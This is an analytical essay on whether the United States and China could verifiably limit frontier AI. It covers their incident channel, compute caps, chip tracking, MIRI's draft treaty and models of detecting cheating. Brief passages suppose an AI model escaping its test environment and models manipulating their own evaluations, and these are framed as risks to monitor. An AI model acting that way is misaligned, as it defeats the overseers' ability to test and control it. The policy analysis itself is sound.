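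During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,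 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Compliance with a firm duty to report incidents would also be hard to verify. Outsiders could learn of the Hugging Face hack because the victim was another company. If a model escaped its test environment but never left the developer's network, a foreign government might never hear of it. Satellites and chip registries would not reveal the escape, so the evidence would have to come from insiders, outside evaluators or spies.

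The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the round took place on time or what it produced. A November 24 photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as set for November. In that op-ed, Gilad Abiri suggests the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. That would come closer to a limit than anything the governments have announced.

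Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions and that humans should always be involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is more general. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, and does not mention military decisions. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would also be very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for a human decision can look the same from outside as one that does not. President Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement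 about using nuclear weapons in November 2024, also without any means of verification.

So the two governments will make promises that nobody can verify, at least when the promises are vague and require them to give up little. They may still need verification before they accept a limit that would make them give up a lot. Their reasons for rejecting such limits help test whether they do.

### The reasons Washington gives

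In September, when he and Xi agreed on the alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued similarly after Shenzhen that American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, objects to international control itself. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. His objection would also apply to verification by an international inspectorate. The tools and institutions for checking a limit may be missing partly because the administration does not want them.

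David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had a different objection to Amodei's November proposals for American legislation. According to Axios, he called them "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The dispute was about domestic law, so the difficulty of checking on a foreign rival was not an issue.

None of these officials says that the United States would accept a limit if it could catch Chinese cheating. Verification still matters to a country that wants to stay ahead, because it could lose its lead if a rival cheated in secret. An official who assumes that no deal with China can be verified may also see no reason to mention verification. But a government mainly worried about cheating would have an obvious interest in exploring which limits it could check, and there is little public sign of that.

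Meanwhile, the administration has tried to slow China in ways that don't require an agreement. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy with a license was the H200, which he described as Nvidia's second tier.

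### The reasons Beijing gives

Chinese officials reacted to Amodei's September essay within two days. The foreign ministry described the calls for pacing as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer's (2026) assessment for the Carnegie Endowment, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington seeks "technological hegemony", Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry's quoted remarks are about American dominance and do not include the headline's phrase "Cold War script".

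Three researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times gave more detail. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted that cooperation with China would eventually be necessary, while asking Washington to slow China by restricting chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

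Xiang's description is accurate, since the essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. The Chinese response is therefore hard to interpret, because Beijing was rejecting a package that combined a slowdown with measures against China and might respond differently to a slowdown alone. Scott Singer, one of the two Carnegie analysts, thinks the reaction probably reflects geopolitics more than a permanent position. He says it may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of potentially catastrophic risks in their own models.

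Chinese officials have said very little in public about how they would verify a limit. The closest thing is probably 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks from a state-media account known in English as Yuyuan Tantian. It proposes that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and then on which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report them. The account insists that the channel cannot rest on verbal promises. The proposal demands accountability for reporting accidents, but it does not cover limits on training or explain how anyone would discover an unreported incident.

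Yuyuan Tantian also writes that both sides are willing to cooperate and that the main question is how. It wants more countries to have a voice in discussions of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's position. The two governments therefore seem to disagree about who should take part, and they have not yet begun to discuss inspections.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the alert system does not require the two countries to establish strategic trust first, because it rests on vulnerabilities they share. He wants named contacts, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents. These would help if both sides used them, but earlier hotlines have worked inconsistently. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

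### Who would be left ahead?

Salib and Goldstein argue that there is no deal because China will not accept permanent second place, which has little to do with cheating. Negotiators can design a limit that either preserves the two countries' relative positions or changes them.

Suppose that the largest training run American developers can manage is 400 units of compute and the largest Chinese run is 100, and that both double every year. These figures are invented. After three years, different limits would give these results:

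| Limit | Largest US run | Largest Chinese run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 800 | 4 to 1 |
| Freeze at today's level | 400 | 100 | 4 to 1 |
| Growth of no more than 50% a year | 1,350 | 338 | 4 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 800 | 800 | 800 | 1 to 1 |

The freeze and the growth limit would both keep China at a quarter of the American level for as long as the agreement lasts. Perfect verification would not make that more acceptable to Beijing, and might make it less acceptable by removing any chance of catching up in secret. A common ceiling would let China catch up, but an American government that sees its lead as its best defense would probably refuse the ceiling even if it could check every chip in China.

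Export controls also complicate the ceiling. If they cut Chinese growth to 40% a year, China would need just over six years to reach 800 instead of three years. Chinese negotiators therefore have a reason to discuss chip controls together with any limit, but Amodei wants to keep the two separate. Salib and Goldstein recommend a threat of throttling, which could give China a reason to accept a deal. Better verification could only assure China that the United States was complying with it.

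The size of the American lead also depends on whether one compares models or chips. Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind at the cutting edge of AI models. Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind". If both are right, a freeze on the number of chips would lock in a bigger Chinese disadvantage than a freeze on model capability. Outsiders can count chips much more easily than they can measure capability, so the limit that is easier to verify may be the one China likes less.

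George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China sees an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Chen said at the Shenzhen summit that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

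### Evidence that verification does matter

The best evidence for the other side comes from people who already want a slowdown. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September, nearly 1,400 had signed, according to Leicht and Singer. They asked for tools rather than an immediate limit, which suggests that many of them think the tools have to come first.

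Singer agrees that verification tools are essential where trust is scarce, because they let companies show that they are keeping their promises. He calls the science nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. His co-author Anton Leicht says that for pacing in the United States alone, the companies would need a common standard for what counts as "paced", then a way to evaluate compliance, and then a government that considers pacing desirable. Verification technology addresses the second of these requirements. Leicht says that Trump has indicated he is not interested in pacing, that Congress seems unlikely to act in time, and that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. A working verification system would not remove these political and legal obstacles.

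The Institute for Progress proposes using the US-China dialogue to prepare for verification, and Chinese researchers helped write *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. Experts in both countries evidently think the problem is worth solving. Their work shows that experts can cooperate on verification below the level of governments, as seismologists did when they prepared the test ban, but not that either government would sign an agreement once the experts had finished.

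The two governments also distrust each other. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless. American officials who believe the accusation are unlikely to accept an unverified Chinese promise about training runs, so verification would almost certainly become a central demand if serious negotiations began.

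### How to tell the explanations apart

On the public record, neither Washington nor Beijing showed much interest in limiting AI in 2026, so missing verification was not what held them back. Officials in both countries openly refused for other reasons and made little use of verification as an excuse. Those who made verification a condition for limits were mainly company leaders and analysts. The first obstacle was disagreement over who would end up ahead. Verification is probably the next, and it could be just as hard to overcome.

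This judgment relies on what officials say in public, where they have reasons to sound firm. Private negotiating positions could look different. Future events could also help to separate the explanations:

| Event | If verification is the main obstacle | If relative position is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers show that they can reliably check large training runs | Both governments become more willing to discuss limits | Little changes |
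| China catches up with American models | Little changes | Beijing becomes more interested in a freeze |
| One side offers a cap on data centers large enough to see from orbit | The other negotiates over how to check it | The other refuses, or argues about the level of the cap |

The offer of a visible cap would be the most informative, because satellites can already find the largest sites and neither side could easily blame a refusal on missing technology. The United States would have more to lose at first, because it leads and a common cap would restrain it before anyone else. An American refusal would therefore be better evidence of a wish to protect that lead than of a fear of cheating.

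If a government named the verification terms on which it would accept a limit, that would be stronger evidence that missing verification is holding it back than spending on verification research would be. A government gives up much less by funding research than by accepting a limit, and it could fund research for years to put off a decision. In the 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on the number of inspections, but each had named terms on which it claimed it would sign. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly done the same for a limit on AI.

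Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they set deadlines for the incident channel and a penalty for failing to report, as Yuyuan Tantian suggests, each government will have its first AI commitment from the other that is specific enough to verify.

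## What is gained and lost by starting with partly verifiable limits?

If the United States and China wanted to limit frontier AI, they could sign an agreement now that covers only what each can already observe, or wait until they can verify much more. If they sign now, one side might cheat without being caught, but if they wait, dangerous training might by then need so few chips that nobody can find the site.

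### What an agreement would add to intelligence

The two governments already watch each other's data centers. An agreement would give them a baseline to compare with what they see. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing their locations, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. The parties would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

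A state that means to cheat will leave its secret site off the register, but the duty to declare sites still changes what the other side has to prove. Today, an American analyst who finds an unfamiliar Chinese data center has probably found a legal business. Under the agreement, an unlisted site would be a violation whatever its chips were computing. The false register would also have to match customs data, sales records and satellite images for years, and the cheating state could not be sure which of these the other side had.

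An early agreement would also give inspectors and diplomats practice. Inspectors would learn to count chips without seeing customers' data, and hosts would learn to admit foreigners without losing secrets. But cheats would also get practice at hiding violations, as the growth of Soviet concealment after SALT I suggests. Visits to willing hosts probably help more with settling routine problems than with preparing inspectors for deception.

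Finally, the parties could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and not to hide what the agreement covers. The promise about satellites would change little in peacetime. The promise about concealment might matter more, because a company can now lawfully put a roof over its cooling fans without giving foreign governments grounds to complain. As under SALT I, though, the promise would protect monitoring only of the items the agreement limits.

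### What two years of waiting would cost

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure progress for the evaluator METR by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks it is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. A two-year wait would span 24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and

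2^6.7 ≈ 100.

If the trend held, models would go from tasks of about three working days to tasks of more than a working year. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, task length would increase about elevenfold. Over five years, task length would increase more than 100,000-fold on the current trend, which is a good reason not to extrapolate it that far.

The figure may also overstate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not make waiting less harmful, because dividing the measure by 33 at both the start and the end of the wait leaves the same hundredfold rise. The growth rate matters more, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal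 horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these claims properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

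Better algorithms affect verification more directly, because they shrink the facility that a forbidden project needs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. The table applies these rates to a capability that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP, or 100,000 H100s running for 290 days.

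| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | H100s needed for a 290-day run after two years | Time until 10,000 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 25,000 | 3.3 years |
| Factor of 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,000 | 2.1 years |
| Factor of 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,800 | 15 months |
| Factor of 60 | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 28 | 7 months |

The last column shows roughly when such a project could escape detection by satellite. Every state could also obey a ban fixed at 10²⁷ FLOP and still build what it was meant to prevent.

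Signing early would not stop this erosion by itself, but a cap on the size of training runs might slow algorithmic progress somewhat. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose gains grow with scale. One was the switch to an early form of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. If efficiency gains depend on ever larger runs, the cap would reduce them too. This evidence relies partly on extrapolation and ends before AI systems began doing much of the research.

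Undeclared chips may accumulate while governments wait for better verification. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. To take invented figures, if governments can trace 95% of 20 million chips, 1 million are missing. If they can later trace 98% of 80 million, 1.6 million are missing despite better tracking. But hidden chips wear out and become obsolete, and new ones could have location checks built in. Waiting is less risky if governments require those checks now, which they can do without a treaty.

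A model trained during the wait could be harder to deal with than the chips. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. If a dangerous model already existed when governments signed an agreement, they would have to monitor the small clusters that could run it as well as the large ones that could train it. Barnett assumes that today's models are not yet dangerous, but he counts as dangerous any model that greatly helps to develop a dangerous successor. If METR is right about Anthropic, some models may already be close to doing that.

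Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The reversible ones include a state subverting the monitoring of its chips and states refusing inspection, the failures that most concern people who want to wait. The almost irreversible ones include algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the difference between them is probably the best argument for starting early, even with a monitoring system that may have to be replaced, because governments cannot erase knowledge of the algorithms developed while they wait.

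Public support for restraint could rise or fall. Barnett expects people and businesses to become more dependent on AI, which would make restraint less popular. For now, 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026).

### What an early agreement could get wrong

Officials might read too much into finding nothing. Suppose they see a 20% chance that the other side is cheating, and their monitors would detect cheating 60% of the time. If a year passes without a detection, the chance of cheating falls to

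(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%.

If each year is an independent test, three years without a detection reduce the chance of cheating to under 2%. But if the monitors miss cheating because it happens where they can never look, the second and third years add no information and the chance stays at 9%. Governments could limit this danger by continuing to spend on intelligence as if they had no agreement, though it is less certain that legislatures would keep paying for it.

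An agreement may also bind an open society more tightly than a closed one. American companies face scrutiny from reporters, courts, shareholders and employees who can resign and talk. A secret program on a Chinese military site faces far less. Suppose that, under the same rules, the United States would be caught cheating 90% of the time and China 45%. If the gain from undetected cheating equaled the loss from being caught, only the United States would be deterred. Article X of the draft is meant to narrow this gap by banning retaliation against whistleblowers and offering them asylum and safe travel, which would help someone who could reach a border. The objection also applies less to large data centers, which satellites can see in either country.

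A single exposed violation or false alarm could discredit later agreements. If monitors watch 500 large sites and wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent ones each year, they will raise about ten false alarms. If there is one real violation and they have a 60% chance of finding it, only about one alarm in eighteen will be real. The draft agreement allows escalation from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, but only as a last resort and on credible evidence. With monitoring this uncertain, governments must begin by asking questions when an alarm is raised, and they should tell their publics in advance to expect some false alarms.

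A weak first treaty could become permanent. The 1963 test ban may have delayed a complete ban by reducing public pressure, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The usual reply is that countries would not have agreed to a stronger treaty in either case. They may not agree to a strong AI treaty now either, but they would be more likely to in two years if verification improved quickly. The risk of getting stuck with a weak treaty is therefore greatest when a better one is close.

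The leading state also gives up more under a common ceiling. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would cede the American technological lead. In 2025 they guessed that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. At METR's current doubling rate, a six-month lead is about a threefold difference in time horizon. An official who expects that lead to decide a war will not give it up for a register of data centers, though one who expects China to catch up anyway has less to lose.

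Both leaders might worry about being overtaken by a third country. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly the whole supply chain for advanced chips, so countries outside it would have to rely on aging chips. The team admits that better algorithms could eventually make up for the lack of chips, but thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years. At the faster rates in the table, it would take much less time.

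### What a first agreement could contain

A first agreement could require each side to declare training runs above a high threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, before they start. A notice might give the site, the dates, the planned compute and the developer. The other side could compare the notice with construction and power supply, although it could not confirm the compute. The notices would still give both governments a record to examine if a model later proved too capable for its declared training.

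The parties could also cap the size of the largest data centers. A site's power is easier to estimate by satellite than its computing capacity, so the cap would have to be in megawatts, and it would gradually weaken as chips improved. If computing capacity per megawatt rose at other sites as Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site, a 500 MW cap would have to fall to about 180 MW by 2028 to hold computing capacity constant. The cap would also encourage developers to spread their chips across smaller sites, which are harder to detect, so the duty to declare would have to cover sites well below the cap.

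A safety margin can absorb some cheating and some algorithmic progress. Let D be the compute at which a model becomes dangerous, m the factor by which a violator could exceed the cap unnoticed, r the yearly improvement in algorithms and t the years until the next review. The cap should then be no higher than

D / (m × rᵗ).

If D is 10²⁷, m is 2 and r is 3, a one-year term allows a cap of about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a three-year term allows only about 1.9 × 10²⁵. If r is 6, the three-year cap falls to 2.3 × 10²⁴, close to the 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft. Frequent reviews allow a higher cap, so companies can keep doing more. Nobody knows D, and it can't be derived from the formula. Governments would probably argue about it more than about the rest of the formula.

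Short terms give a state less reason to comply, because it expects the agreement to end soon. They also give each side a regular opportunity to demand concessions. The parties could reduce both problems if the duties to declare and not to interfere were permanent, unlike those in New START, and only the numerical limits expired.

The agreement would also need a procedure for handling suspected violations. Scher and colleagues would require a government to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the agreement's council then called for an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials could watch it and search departing vehicles. This is very fast for diplomacy, but it could still be too slow for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could pass in three days. A cap of 10²⁷ would leave plenty of time, because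 the same chips would need a thousand times as long to reach it.

A more serious weakness is that the inspections need the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of MIRI's proposal, describes a council of fifteen that approves inspections by majority vote. That removes the veto, but neither country is likely to let thirteen other governments decide when foreigners enter its military sites.

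Suspicion of cheating and evidence of danger call for different responses. The two countries could agree on warning signs of danger, as Wagman proposes, such as models getting better at manipulating their own evaluations. A government could then slow down in response to these signs without accusing anyone of cheating.

### How MIRI's draft would come into force

Few governments would go straight to a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, so Scher and colleagues sketch a path in stages, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such:

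1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, disclose their most consequential systems and data center locations to each other once a year, and give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify what chips are doing.
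4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment and the social problems of superintelligence.
6. Governments put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence under safeguards.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September resembles part of the second stage. The ban comes only in the fourth stage, after the two countries have tested verification. This path puts MIRI closer to those who would wait for verification than its warnings about delay suggest. By contrast, *A Tentative Draft* advises against smaller first steps that only keep open the option of a halt, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

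Once the agreement was in force, governments would look for the largest clusters first and begin monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. These dates roughly match the time a cluster of each size would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at the draft's optimistic speeds: 28 hours, 12 days and 117 days. The search for clusters between 16 and 100 would take up to two years, even though Article V requires parties to locate and consolidate all of them within 120 days.

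### Does switching chips off answer the case for waiting?

Article VII of the draft contains a fallback for immature verification technology. If the technical body decides it cannot be sufficiently sure what some chips are doing, those chips "must be powered off", and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off.

For declared chips, this rule is a good answer to the case for waiting. An idle chip can't train a model, and checking that it is idle takes little more than a power meter and someone to watch it. The rule also shifts the harm from poor verification from the suspicious government to the owner of the chips, which gives the owner a strong reason to pay for better verification, because every improvement would allow more chips to be switched back on.

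That cost could be enormous. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt site whose equipment lasts five years loses about $21 million in value a day, whether or not it is running. Barnett treats switching off as a last resort for this reason. Limits on the links between chips might let many of them keep serving users, but if those limits failed, the economic loss could end the agreement.

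The draft does not define "sufficient assurance", so the old argument about what counts as adequate verification would resume inside the technical body. Most AI chips are in American data centers, so a strict standard would burden the United States more, and a Chinese representative could insist on one with little loss to China. Under the draft, foreign inspectors would have less access to military and intelligence sites, and verification there would rely more on automated methods, which are the least mature. Applied honestly, the rule would often require those sites to shut down, which no defense ministry is likely to accept.

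The rule does nothing about undeclared chips, and may make them more valuable. Suppose a state hides 20,000 chips while its rival runs 2 million. The hidden site has 1% of the rival's capacity, but if the rule idles 90% of the rival's chips, that share rises to 10%. The rival could switch its idle chips back on soon after discovering the violation, but a state that decided to break the agreement openly could do the same with its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and say that if the chips and their supply chain were destroyed, a state rushing to build superintelligence might need a decade or more. They would still keep the chips because they value the permitted uses.

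So the rule mostly moves the dispute from what chips are doing to whether they exist. This is still progress, because intelligence agencies are much better at finding large sites than at learning what happens inside them. The amount of progress depends on the cap. Hiding enough chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP would be difficult, but by the draft's figures, 100 chips could reach its own cap of 10²⁴ in four months. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) says it would be difficult to confirm that China had collected its citizens' chips. The switch-off rule is therefore a strong reason to sign early if the cap is high, but a much weaker one at the low cap that MIRI proposes.

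### Talks can begin before the details are settled

Scher and colleagues leave many details to unwritten annexes, including the exact definition of an AI chip. Negotiations need not wait for these details. Trade negotiators usually start from a general wish for more trade and learn what the other side will accept as they bargain. Governments also built nuclear arms control one treaty at a time, without first agreeing on a complete design. Until the United States and China negotiate, nobody knows what either would accept in return for a limit, so it is premature to say that one of them would never agree to one.

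Negotiators do need a shared goal. In 2021, members of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a binding pandemic treaty but disagreed about what it should do, and the result was mostly general promises. The United States and China share the goal of keeping control of AI, but they do not yet have a shared goal for how fast it should advance.

The argument also applies only to talks. A government can negotiate for years without risk from a rival's cheating, since it accepts that risk only when it signs an agreement. Amodei's condition that a pause be verifiable therefore allows talks to open immediately.

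### Funding verification now and signing later

A third option is to fund verification research now and postpone the limits until it succeeds. Barnett recommends a fairly demanding version, in which governments would track existing chips, require tamper-resistant location checks on new ones, steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centers, and make developers report their capabilities and incidents. These measures would not halt AI development, but they would make a later halt easier. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, which would avoid repeating every test in each country.

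This course requires little of the leading state and creates no false assurance. But governments would lose the baseline, because each would track its own chips with no duty to show the other. Nothing would restrain development in the meantime, so algorithms would keep improving and developers might train models that nobody can recall. It also depends on governments recognizing when to sign. Barnett doubts that they will, since there may be no clear warning before a point of no return, and Scher compares it to driving towards a cliff in fog.

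The earlier model of the decision to sign can show what the choice depends on. Suppose, using invented figures, that mutual restraint is worth 10 a year, that each year brings a 20% chance of cheating, and that undetected cheating causes a loss of 100. If monitors catch 60% of cheating, a year under the agreement is worth 10 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 2. If better technology, which takes two years to develop, raises detection to 90%, a year is worth 8.

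| Course | Value of each of the first five years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sign now, strengthen the agreement after two years | 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 | 28 |
| Sign now, strengthen it a year early because of the experience gained | 2, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 34 |
| Sign now, strengthen it a year late because the weak agreement seems good enough | 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 | 22 |
| Fund research and sign after two years | 0, 0, 8, 8, 8 | 24 |
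| Fund research and sign after two years, with detection at only 80% because hidden chips have accumulated | 0, 0, 6, 6, 6 | 18 |

Signing now beats waiting by only 4 if the stronger agreement arrives on time, and an eight-month delay would erase that advantage. The choice therefore depends more on whether a weak agreement speeds up or delays a strong one, and on how much harder detection becomes in the meantime, than on how good detection is today. The table also slightly overstates the case for signing early, because it keeps the chance of cheating at 20% even though weak monitoring would probably raise it.

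Governments could reduce the delay by writing the next step into the first agreement. It could lower the cap once inspectors catch, say, 90% of disguised training runs in a joint trial, unless both governments vote to postpone the change. A similar clause would improve the third course, since a government that had promised to sign after a successful trial could not keep funding research indefinitely to avoid a decision.
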